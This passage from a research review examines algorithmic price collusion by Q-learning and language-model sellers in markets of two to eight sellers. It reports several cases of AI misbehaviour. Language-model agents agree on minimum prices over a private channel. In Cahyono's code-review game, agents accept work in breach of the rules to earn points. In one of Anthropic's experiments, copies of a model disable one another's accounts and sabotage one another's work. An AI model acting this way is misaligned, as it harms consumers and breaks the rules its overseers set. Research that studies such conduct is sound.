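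The larger table cannot fully explain the fall in price. In Werner's market, the table has only 216 scores with two sellers and 1,296 with three. With three sellers, his exploration schedule gave even out-of-the-way scores more than a hundred visits, yet the price still fell from 3.97 to 2.26. The difficulty of learning alongside two changing rivals is therefore a likely cause. Hettich's learners succeeded alongside a seller that followed a rule, which supports this explanation, although the rule also discouraged price cuts.

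Incentives may still influence what the programs learn. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor in two-seller markets, the profit gain began a smooth decline well before the discount factor reached the threshold of about 0.40. A third seller raises the reward for undercutting, so it could make high prices harder to learn even though they remain an equilibrium. To separate this effect from that of having another rival whose behavior changes, researchers would have to add learners while holding the payoffs fixed, as Hanaki and Masiliūnas did with people.

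## Whether learned high prices depend on the threat of punishment

The critical discount factor rises with the number of sellers because each seller weighs the gain from undercutting against the loss when its rivals retaliate. This comparison is irrelevant if nobody retaliates or if the sellers haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. The number of sellers may still affect prices in those cases, but the classical theory does not predict by how much. Whether the theory's prediction applies to learning programs therefore depends on whether the threat of retaliation keeps their prices high.

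*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (Calvano et al., 2023) uses the term "spurious collusion" for high prices that arise even though collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium.

### Retaliation in trained pairs

Calvano and colleagues provide the main evidence for punishment. They took pairs of Q-learning programs that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then climbed back, as in a short price war.

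In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on 1,024 pairs in the standard simulated market, forcing one agent in each pair to cut its price. The rival responded with a lower price in 1,013 of them, and prices recovered in 1,006, after about five rounds on average. The forced cut raised the agent's profit by 0.035 in the first round but reduced its later profits by 0.208, after discounting. The cut was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

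A theoretical result for a simpler game offers some support. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes a proof that Q-learning programs with a memory of one round settle on "win-stay, lose-shift" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player using this rule repeats a choice that went well and switches after one that went badly. If its partner defects while it cooperates, the player defects in the next round. After one round of joint defection, both go back to cooperating.

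### What happens when the partner changes

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched off learning in the same pairs and forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response to price rises. It makes the price war look less like a defence against cheating, though it does not rule out punishment, because a strategy could punish any departure from the usual price.

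A simpler explanation for the recovery is that play must eventually repeat itself. The two sellers can be in only 225 situations, and once their strategies are fixed, each situation always leads to the same next one. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same final pattern, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Programs with random tables also returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, though they took about 14 rounds.

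When the programs faced a scripted seller that followed a trigger strategy and started at a cooperative price, 77% undercut it within four rounds and then faced the competitive price forever. The researchers also calculated the most profitable plan against each partner's fixed strategy. It would have raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and in only one pair were both programs already following such a plan. In five pairs trained under conditions closer to those of the original study, the potential gain was still 10.4%. The partner's response therefore makes a single price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned series of cuts would still be profitable. The programs do not find such plans because they have stopped exploring.

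Prices also fell sharply when the programs changed partners. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, pairs that had trained together scored 0.669, while programs matched with partners from other pairs scored 0.134. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after the switch, and their profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 before partly recovering over tens of thousands of rounds. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high price is a convention between the two programs in a pair, and that neither program has a strategy for enforcing it.

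This is strong evidence against a complete punishment scheme, but retaliation may still contribute to high prices. No program in the market could calculate the perfect plan used in the test. Retaliation during learning could also help a pair reach a high price.

The audit covers only two sellers, so predictions about more sellers are inferences from its explanation, which is that the programs learn little about situations they rarely visit. A larger table contains more of these situations. When the table was enlarged by adding prices, with training time fixed, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.24 with 100. A third seller also enlarges the table, so it should weaken coordination too. A newcomer to an established market could break up coordination immediately, because it would put the existing programs in situations they had never learned to handle. Three sellers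 that had trained together from the start would not have this problem.

### Learning errors that move together

Programs can also keep cooperating when they are unable to punish. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied pairs of Q-learning programs with no memory of past rounds, which therefore cannot respond to what a rival has just done. In their game, each player has $2 and can keep it or put it in a pool. The pool grows by some factor, here 1.8, and the two players split it equally. If both invest, each gets $3.60, and if both keep their money, each has $2. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other ends up with $3.80. Keeping the money is always better for the individual, yet the programs invest most of the time, in a recurring cycle:

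1. While both invest, each program occasionally tries keeping its money and earns $3.80. Its score for keeping slowly rises until it overtakes the score for investing.
2. That program starts keeping its money. Its partner now gets only $1.80 from investing and soon stops too.
3. Both earn $2 round after round, so the score for keeping falls quickly. They rarely invest, so the score for investing hardly changes and still reflects the time when both invested.
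4. Investing looks better again, and both return to it at about the same time.

Each program is in effect comparing joint investment with joint keeping, although it controls only its own choice. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They show that the same thing happens when two sellers choose between a high and a low price. If both programs start with the same scores, coupling can persist as long as the share of random choices stays below

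1 − √((2 − g)/g)

where *g* is the growth factor. For a factor of 1.8 the limit is two-thirds, and simulations typically use 10% or less.

When two sellers run identical programs that explore without randomness, they try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what it would earn by undercutting the other. Bichler and colleagues describe simulations by Hansen and colleagues (2021) in which pairs of sellers sometimes explored in this correlated way and ended up with high prices.

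Coupling disappears if a program updates the score of every action after each round, using what that action would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, with any number of opponents, such a program learns to choose the action that is best whatever the others do, if one exists. They analyse coupling only for two players, and *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) extends the analysis to unequal exploration rates, also for two players.

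The equations can be extended to larger groups whose members all start with the same scores. If payoffs depend only on the share of the other players who cooperate, the limit on random choices is the same for any number of players. If more players split a pool that is still multiplied by 1.8, the limit falls from 67% with two players to 42% with three, 36% with four and 29% with ten. Even ten programs that chose randomly 10% of the time could therefore stay coupled.

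This calculation assumes that everyone switches at the same moment, which seems less likely in a large group. When one of ten players stops investing, the others' payoff falls only from $3.60 to $3.24, so they have little reason to follow. But in a market for identical goods, a single seller who undercuts the rest takes all the customers, so the others must react quickly no matter how many there are. These inferences from a two-player model suggest that coupling could fade as the number of players grows in some markets but survive in others.

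### Prices that nobody learns to undercut

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) provides the best evidence on larger groups without punishment. Its simplest programs have no memory of past prices and give no weight to future profit. The goods are identical and cost 2 to supply, and buyers pay up to 10. Each price starts with a random score between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn.

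Each program charges the price with the highest score. If it earns less than that score, it lowers the score, so it tries one price after another. Eventually both programs may happen to charge the same high price. If half the market at that price earns each program more than any of its other scores, both keep charging it. In one run, this happened at a price of 8.89, where each program earned about 3.4. A program that charged one step less would have earned about 6.8, but its score for that price was too low for it to try again.

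Asker and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each number of sellers with programs that updated only the score of the price they had charged. The results changed when the programs instead calculated what every price would have earned in each round and updated all the scores, with all 100 two-seller runs reaching a competitive price after about 105 rounds.

| Sellers | Median final price | Runs ending above the competitive price |
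|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.39 | 100% |
| 3 | 2.84 | 71.5% |
| 4 | 2.13 | 19.9% |
| 5 | 2.03 | 12.1% |
| 10 | 2.03 | 0.1% |

Adding sellers almost eliminated high prices in a market where no seller could punish another. A drop in high prices as sellers are added is therefore not evidence that punishment had been keeping prices up. The drop here probably occurred because all the sellers must choose the same price at once, and each then gets a smaller share of the profit, which is less likely to exceed its scores for other prices.

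The decline was much slower with logit demand, where a seller that undercuts the others does not take the whole market. Prices still ended above the competitive level in 72% of runs with four sellers, 67% with five and 61% with six. The lock-in theorem in *Learning to Charge More* applies to every price on the grid, so it shows that high prices are possible in large markets. The simulations show how often high prices occurred in two particular markets.

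More exploration makes these mistakes less common. When Asker and colleagues made two programs choose at random more often, the median price fell, but was still 4.15 at the highest setting, where about 40% of choices were random after 10,000 rounds. In simulations of firms that operate batteries, Abada and Lambin (2023, *Artificial Intelligence*) also attribute seemingly collusive behavior to imperfect exploration. Sellers can make a similar mistake when they estimate demand. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) finds that sellers who ignore their competitors' prices can still end up charging more than the competitive price.

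### Adding memory and patience

Asker and colleagues also gave programs a memory of the last round's prices and a discount factor of 0.95, which made punishment possible. They ran 100 simulations of each kind. The monopoly price was again 10, and the highest competitive price was 2.51.

| Median final price | 2 sellers | 3 sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that update only the price they charged | 10.00 | 9.17 |
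| Programs that update every price | 6.25 | 3.34 |

The programs that update every price would compete if they ignored the future, so their high prices must depend on their estimates of what happens later. Adding a third seller removed most of the excess above the competitive level. This fits the classical theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of punishment, because the programs never test what would follow a price they do not charge. Their estimates also depend partly on their random starting scores.

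Programs that update only the price they charged behaved differently. With two sellers, the median price was 8.75 even when the programs gave the future no weight, so most of the excess over the competitive price did not require a threat of punishment. Adding a third seller brought the price close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory, but hardly lowered it when they had memory and gave weight to the future. This may be because memory gives the programs many more situations in which they can get stuck at a high price.

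How the programs learned could affect prices more than how many programs there were. Giving two patient programs the information that demand falls as price rises let them rule out some of their mistaken scores and lowered the median price from 10 to 7.50. Adding a third seller lowered the price by less.

### High prices without threats or mistakes

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can stay high even when both sellers respond sensibly to each other's choice of program. The first seller uses a no-regret program, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. The second seller knows this and draws its price from the same probability distribution in every round. Because it never reacts to the first seller's prices, it cannot threaten to punish a price cut.

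Suppose the goods are identical and free to produce, and buyers pay up to 1. The second seller draws its price at random so that it is at least *x* with probability 0.37/*x*, for any *x* between 0.37 and 1. If the first seller charges *x*, it sells with that probability and earns *x* × 0.37/*x* = 0.37 on average, whatever *x* is. A tiny change to the lottery makes the highest price slightly more profitable than the rest, so the first seller's learning program settles close to 1. The second seller is then cheaper in about 63% of rounds and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 0.74 on average, compared with almost nothing under competition.

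If the first seller uses a stricter type of no-regret program, some lottery makes this kind of outcome an equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither seller can gain appreciably by switching to another program. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the price converges to the competitive level if both sellers use common no-regret programs.

The model has only two sellers, so applying it to larger markets requires inference. If a third seller also used a no-regret program, the two learning programs would compete for the same customers, and each would gain by charging slightly less than the other. With identical goods, their prices should fall towards cost. If the third seller used a fixed lottery instead, the two lotteries together could give the learning program the same odds as before, and the average price could stay at 0.74. The two-seller proofs do not show whether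 both sellers would choose such lotteries. Hettich's simulations with a rule-following third seller showed a similar contrast.

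## Prices set by language-model agents in markets of two to eight sellers

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets and may need a million rounds to settle on a price. A language model can reach a high, stable price within a few dozen rounds because its training text includes accounts of price wars, cartels and the textbook theory of competition. Language models therefore avoid much of the slow learning that seems to weaken collusion among three or four Q-learning programs. There is little evidence on whether extra sellers still affect collusion, since nearly all experiments with language-model sellers use two.

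### How a language model sets a price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, introduced the design that most later experiments follow. Each seller is a separate copy of a model. In every round it receives a prompt with five parts:

1. a goal in everyday language, which is to maximise profit in the long run
2. the cost of a unit and a ceiling on the price
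3. the prices of all sellers over the last 100 rounds, with the seller's own sales and profits
4. notes that the model wrote for itself in the previous round, because it otherwise remembers nothing from one round to the next
5. instructions to explain its reasoning, update its notes and choose a price.

The prompt does not describe demand, suggest collusion or retaliation, or mention that the rival is also a program.

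Fish and colleagues first tested five models as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs, and the other four models never did. They then put pairs of GPT-4 sellers in the standard simulated market for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. One prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts but were significantly higher with the first, and joint profits came close to the monopoly level.

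Sellers also tended to follow each other's prices, which Fish and colleagues regard as consistent with reward and punishment. But the response was small. With the first prompt, a 10-cent lower price from one seller was associated with a price about 1 cent lower from the other in the next round. This average comes mostly from ordinary fluctuations, so it does not show how a seller would respond to a large, deliberate cut.

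A later version of the study tested more directly whether fear of a price war keeps prices high. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes, the researchers returned finished games to an earlier round, replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and resumed play. Prices were significantly higher than in the original games. A sentence in its notes can make a language model more cautious, whereas a Q-learning program can learn that undercutting is costly only by trying it many times.

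### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues ran the main test of how the number of sellers affects prices. Every seller used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and the prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95. They ran each market size ten times. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

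The last two columns below use the correct benchmark for each market size instead of the published two-seller benchmark, on the assumption that all sellers charged the average price.

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Published markup | Corrected markup | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
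| 5 | never | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The five-seller price is the average of the lowest price in the final round, so the true markup was probably more than 15%.

Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price and colluded slightly better than two. Collusion weakened only when a fourth seller joined. Among people and Q-learning programs, collusion usually drops most between two sellers and three. Keppo and colleagues conclude that the classical prediction holds for language models. Their results for four and five sellers support this, but their result for three does not.

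Luck may partly explain why three sellers hit the monopoly price so precisely, because theirs is a round number, 2.00. The monopoly prices for two and four sellers are 1.925 and 2.054. Language models seem to choose round prices often. In a later experiment by Lee, every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at exactly 2.50. But a tendency toward round numbers does not explain why two or four sellers did not also choose 2.00, which would have earned them nearly the full monopoly profit.

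Neither impatience nor slow detection of price cuts can explain the decline with four and five sellers. Five sellers in this market need a discount factor of at least 0.62 to sustain the monopoly price, and the prompt specified 0.95. Every seller also saw its rivals' past prices.

The rule for deciding when prices had settled may partly explain why they never did with five sellers. One seller straying from the others restarts the count of 100 rounds for everyone. If each seller independently strayed in 1% of rounds, two sellers would have a 13% chance of completing 100 rounds without interruption, and five would have less than a 1% chance. Price levels are therefore better evidence of weaker collusion than the time prices took to settle.

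Keppo and colleagues also read the sellers' explanations for their prices. In markets of three, sellers wrote confidently that they were holding the price at 2.00 because it matched what the others charged. With four, they wrote more about testing prices. With five, they wrote about the risk of being undercut and starting a race to the bottom. Keppo and colleagues infer that coordination is difficult because sellers are uncertain about each other, not because their computing ability is limited. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiments with people also suggest that this uncertainty is the obstacle. But the quoted explanations are only examples, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its price.

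### Four sellers running other models

Lee's experiment shows how much these results depend on the model. It used the same market with four sellers, all running the same model, and repeated each market 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. Lee chose the cheapest version of each company's model and set its reasoning to the minimum.

| Model | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
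|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The difference between Claude and DeepSeek is about as large as the drop from two sellers to five in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. Claude sellers settled on a common price within 10 to 15 rounds, while the four sellers in the earlier experiment took more than 500 rounds to meet its stricter test.

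The figure for GPT-5 nano is negative because in most runs its sellers drifted to prices so high that many buyers left, not because they competed. Gemini sellers made a similar mistake in four runs, keeping their opening price of 3.00 and earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Q-learning programs usually start by pushing prices down towards the competitive level and raise them later. Claude and Gemini sellers instead opened above the monopoly price and then cut. They responded to about half of all new undercuts by lowering their own price during the first 30 rounds, but to only about a fifth after that. High prices lasted because the sellers had largely stopped reacting to undercuts, which does not look like the swift retaliation in the classical theory.

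If prices start high and fall until the sellers stop reacting to one another, the number of sellers could also matter because a larger group has more members who might make the next cut. Lee tested only markets of four sellers, so the experiment cannot show whether prices fall further in larger groups.

The sellers' notes don't reliably show which models collude. DeepSeek sellers mentioned price wars in 53% of rounds and Claude sellers in only 4%, though Claude markets were far more collusive. These counts include markets that mixed models. The test with planted notes indicates that concern about price wars in the notes may raise a given model's prices without explaining why one model charges more than another.

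### A third seller that cannot cooperate

Adding a third seller did not weaken collusion in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, but that seller could join the other two at the high price. Garra tested the effect of adding a seller that could not charge the high price. He first put two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the standard market with the prompts written by Fish and colleagues. With the prompt that warned against unprofitable actions, the two sellers charged 1.73 on average, 57% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

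Garra then added a seller that drew a random price each round, centred on the old competitive price of 1.47. The two language models lowered their average price to 1.33, below the 1.38 they would have charged in a one-round equilibrium against such a rival. With two sellers, all seven runs had ended above the competitive price, but none did after the random seller joined.

Garra notes that the random seller both took customers and disrupted the interaction between the other two, so the experiment cannot separate these effects. It also had only seven runs for each prompt. Still, the contrast with the three identical sellers resembles Hettich's result for learning programs, where a third seller disrupted coordination less when it matched the lowest price than when it also learned. In both cases, the effect of adding a seller depended on how it set its price.

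### Anthropic's markets of three to eight sellers

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, reports much easier collusion in larger groups. It describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and was told to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

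This is explicit collusion, not tacit collusion, and it fits Fonseca and Normann's finding that talking raises prices even among eight people.

After Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents could still see one another's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic describes this as collusion too. If that is right, tacit collusion can arise in larger groups than those in which the DeepSeek sellers failed to settle.

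However, matching prices do not by themselves show collusion, because fully competitive sellers of identical goods would also charge nearly the same price, just above the wholesale price of 10. Anthropic does not report the price levels, so readers cannot calculate a markup or a profit gain. It also does not state how many games it ran, how long they lasted, which model the agents used or how the results differed between three sellers and eight. The game shows that language-model agents in groups of this size can agree on prices when they can talk, but not how the number of sellers affects collusion.

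### Why the two results may differ

The sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues could not talk, so the private channel explains the agreements on minimum prices, but not the price matching through the public board.

Differences between models are a more likely explanation. In Lee's market, four Claude sellers with reasoning switched off colluded far more than four DeepSeek sellers. Anthropic does not name the model in its pricing game, but the other experiments in its report use Claude models, mostly newer and larger than the one Lee tested.

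A stronger model does not necessarily collude better. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their two-seller market with the stronger GPT-5-mini, the average price was 2.31, which they report as 57% above the competitive level. This is well above the monopoly price of 1.925, and two sellers who both charged it would have a profit gain of only about 0.14, compared with 0.91 for the weaker DeepSeek model. They did not test GPT-5-mini with more than two sellers.

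Anthropic does not say whether the goods were identical, and one agent's offer to coordinate "who covers which niches" suggests they may not have been. If they were identical, the result would be harder to explain, because eight sellers would need a discount factor of at least 0.875.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one serves every buyer. Most standard learning programs ended up pricing near cost, but language models could keep prices well above cost when they chose a new price every round and saw the full list of past prices.

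Every 25 rounds, other language models in the same study received a summary of their own past profits and produced a set of probabilities from which a program drew their prices. Pairs of these sellers moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues argue that raw price histories make a high-price convention easy to recognise and maintain, while sellers given summaries search for a price and move lower whenever a high one fails. The two designs differ in several ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of seeing rivals' prices.

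Exact public prices may therefore have helped Anthropic's agents, but the sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues could also see one another's prices. The timing may have differed. If Anthropic's agents could change a listing before customers bought, they could match a lower price immediately, and the undercutter would gain nothing. Anthropic does not describe the order of moves, so this is a guess.

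The length of play could also matter. Claude and Gemini sellers open above the monopoly price and take time to lower their prices, so a short game could look collusive even if prices would later have fallen. Keppo and colleagues required agreement within 5% for 100 rounds, a much harder test than matching prices for a few rounds. The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to, because the five DeepSeek sellers were still charging at least 15% more than the competitive price after 1,000 rounds. A fair comparison would use the same model, demand and communication rules for every group size from two to eight, which neither experiment did.

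### Whether collusion outlasts its incentive and its partners

These experiments start every market with a fixed group of sellers. In real markets, sellers come and go, so the effect of an added seller may depend on how closely the existing sellers keep to their pricing pattern. High prices mostly disappeared when Q-learning programs were paired with programs they had not trained with.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested whether language models behave the same way, but outside a market. Two agents each checked a piece of computer code for errors and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after receiving its partner's complete record of the work. The message channel was too small for that record, so an agent obeying the rules had to reject. But agents were scored on judging the work correctly, and accepting usually earned points.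 Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted.

After each pair had colluded twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from that point under different conditions. In one condition, the agents learned that the points had stopped, but GPT-6-Luna pairs still colluded in 56% of rounds, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite pairs in 97% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash pairs in 100%. Pairs that had never received points did not collude. Erasing both agents' memories ended collusion, so the record of past rounds was sustaining it.

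In another condition, Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer that had no memory of the earlier rounds. With the points switched off, the remaining agent kept accepting in 56% to 99% of its decisions, depending on the model, but the newcomer never accepted. With the points still on, newcomers could learn to accept too. The table shows how many runs returned to collusion within five rounds.

| Model | One experienced agent and one newcomer | Two newcomers |
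|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

An experienced agent can therefore speed up collusion with a stranger, which Q-learning programs with strategies fitted to one rival do not seem to do. However, keeping a price high differs from accepting a partner's work because a seller can take its rivals' customers by lowering its price, while an agent in this game cannot profit at its partner's expense by breaking the pattern. Cahyono studied only pairs of agents, and the persistence found in them is closer to that of a convention.

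A small pricing experiment in the same study gave a different result. Three of five pairs of GPT-6-Luna sellers reached collusive prices. When Cahyono let these pairs continue for ten more rounds each, both sellers stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds. After he replaced one seller in each pair, both were in that range in only 9 of 30 rounds. The newcomers opened near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price, rather than undercutting their rivals. Cahyono concludes that this market was not a usable test of whether collusion persists, because new sellers did not start from competitive prices.

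## When many agents run the same model or pricing software

In the largest market that Keppo and colleagues tested, the five sellers were copies of one language model with the same prompt. In the theory, they are five players, but they may not decide as independently as five shopkeepers would. Firms in real markets can also buy their pricing software from the same vendor. A hundred agents that share a model or vendor could behave like anywhere from one to a hundred independent players.

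### Counting decision-makers

Suppose ten sellers of identical goods compete on price. If each decides for itself, they can keep to the high price only if their discount factor is at least 0.90, by the 1 − 1/*n* formula.

If the ten sellers instead buy their pricing from two vendors, and each vendor sets five sellers' prices to maximise their joint profit, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion falls to 0.50. This is because each vendor's clients already collect half of the collusive profit, so undercutting the other vendor would only double their profit for one round. At a discount factor of 0.80, ten separate sellers would have to sell at cost, while the two vendors could sustain the monopoly price.

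In general, a decision-maker that controls a share *s* of the collusive profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*. The one with the smallest share has the strongest incentive to undercut, so its threshold applies to the whole market. If every seller gets a tenth of the profit, the thresholds are as follows:

| Who sets the ten prices | Smallest share | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
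| Ten separate sellers | 10% | 0.90 |
| One vendor with nine clients, one independent seller | 10% | 0.90 |
| Two vendors, with seven clients and three | 30% | 0.70 |
| Two vendors with five clients each | 50% | 0.50 |
| One vendor with ten clients | 100% | 0 |

The second row has only two decision-makers, but the independent seller is as tempted as it would be if there were ten. The vendor could change that only by leaving the seller a larger share of the market.

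Two vendors behave like two sellers only if each aims to maximise its clients' joint profit and the clients cannot or will not override it. If a vendor runs a separate copy of its program for each client, and each copy maximises that client's profit alone, there are still ten players. If a client can charge slightly less than the recommended price, it could take the whole market, which brings the threshold back to 0.90.

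Shared vendors can raise prices without colluding if the goods differ. In the standard simulated market, the competitive price with ten separate sellers is 1.28. A vendor that sets five of the ten prices gains nothing when one of its clients takes customers from another, so it has less reason to cut prices. With two such vendors, the competitive price is about 1.49. Compared with ten separate sellers, that price gives a profit gain of about 0.30, although neither vendor has threatened to punish the other.

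### How alike copies behave

Copies of a language model that work for different owners have separate goals, and each can deviate, so they do not meet these conditions. They may still make the same choices. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance", because only the model, the software around it and the information it has received distinguish one agent from another. Its experiments produced several examples:

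- Thirty agents started work on a shared game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their own branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- Agents asked to write short fiction, with no guidance on the subject, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- Over half of a group told to create something impressive built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself.

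Anthropic did not report how people or a mixture of models would have done on the same tasks. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run models from more than one company.

A standard statistical formula shows how much even modest similarity matters. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of *r*, the average choice of *n* agents is as variable as the average of

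n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and no number of extra agents can raise the figure above ten. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred agents are equivalent to about two. But the formula measures only how independently the agents behave. Each of the hundred might still gain by undercutting the others.

Similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice. If fifty agents each pick a common target 95% of the time, they all succeed together only 8% of the time when they choose independently, but 95% of the time when they always choose alike. But similarity hurts when agents need to do different things. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run,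 they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Similarity can also undermine cooperation. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. The same can happen to two copies that choose between a high and a low price in the standard simulated market. Each reasons that the low price earns more whatever the other does, so both choose it and earn 0.22 each, instead of the 0.34 each would earn if both chose the high price. If each seller instead assumed that the other would make the same choice, both would keep their prices high. Decision theorists disagree about whether this would be rational, since neither seller's choice causes the other's.

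Anthropic also attributes the collusion in its pricing game to agents acting alike, but it reported no games with mixed models, which would have tested this explanation.

Another of its experiments shows that agents running the same model can still work against one another when their instructions conflict. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and at first none knew the others existed. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, but most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

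### Mixing different kinds of agents

If similarity helps sellers collude, differences between them should make collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues tested this in two-seller markets, running each combination ten times. Their prompts gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers a discount factor of 0. The profit gains below assume that both sellers charged the price shown.

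| Sellers | Price | Markup over competitive price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Language model and Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Language model and Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% | 0.38 |
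| Larger and smaller language model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |

Prices never settled in the two combinations with a Q-learner, so the table gives the average of the lower price in the final round.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience disrupt collusion, but impatience alone could explain their result. When one seller was patient and the other impatient, the price was about halfway between the prices for two patient sellers and two impatient ones.

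The result for unequal information is also hard to interpret, because they did not test a pair in which neither seller could see its rival's prices. In their theoretical model, the critical discount factor becomes

(D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

where ρ is the probability that the rival detects a price cut, and *C*, *D* and *N* are the profits from colluding, undercutting and competing. In the standard simulated market, a discount factor of 0.95 would be enough to sustain collusion even if the rival noticed only about one cut in thirty. The seller without price data could also see its own sales fall. Collusion may therefore have been possible, but the sellers failed to reach it. In one run, the seller without price data stayed at 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried a higher price. The rival then settled at 1.55.

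Keppo and colleagues argue that the language model and the Q-learner failed to coordinate because a Q-learner cannot interpret a language model's attempts to signal cooperation. But the Q-learner's training may also explain the failure. They had trained it against another Q-learner, and Q-learners trained this way stop charging most of the extra price when they are paired with a new Q-learner. A fair test would need a Q-learner trained with a language model from the start.

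A model with 32 billion parameters paired with one with 14 billion charged almost as much as two large models did, but took 458 rounds to reach stable prices instead of 195. In one run, the larger model kept its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow. Once the smaller model had settled on a high price, the larger one charged slightly less. Both were versions of DeepSeek-R1, so this does not show what would happen with models from different companies.

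Differences between sellers can even bring them closer to perfect collusion. In five runs each with the stronger GPT-5-mini, prices averaged 2.31 for two patient sellers, 2.00 for a patient and an impatient one, and 2.09 when only one could see its rival's prices. The two patient sellers earned less than the other pairs because they overshot the monopoly price of 1.925 and drove many buyers away. By the same calculation as in the table, the profit gain rose from 0.14 to about 0.96 when sellers differed in patience and to about 0.83 when they differed in information. Keppo and colleagues nevertheless treat the lower prices as weaker collusion.

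A difference in learning speed between pricing programs may only delay collusion. Hettich put a fast deep Q-network in a market with a slower Q-learning program. After 100,000 rounds, the fast program earned more than the monopoly profit, while the slow one earned close to the competitive profit. The fast program had kept its price low, and its rival could not adapt quickly enough to stop losing customers. After a million rounds, the two had learned to collude about as well as two programs of the same type.

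Cahyono studied collusion outside markets, between pairs of agents that checked each other's code. When an agent running a different model replaced one of the pair, collusion resumed in 69 of 90 runs.

### Petrol stations in Germany

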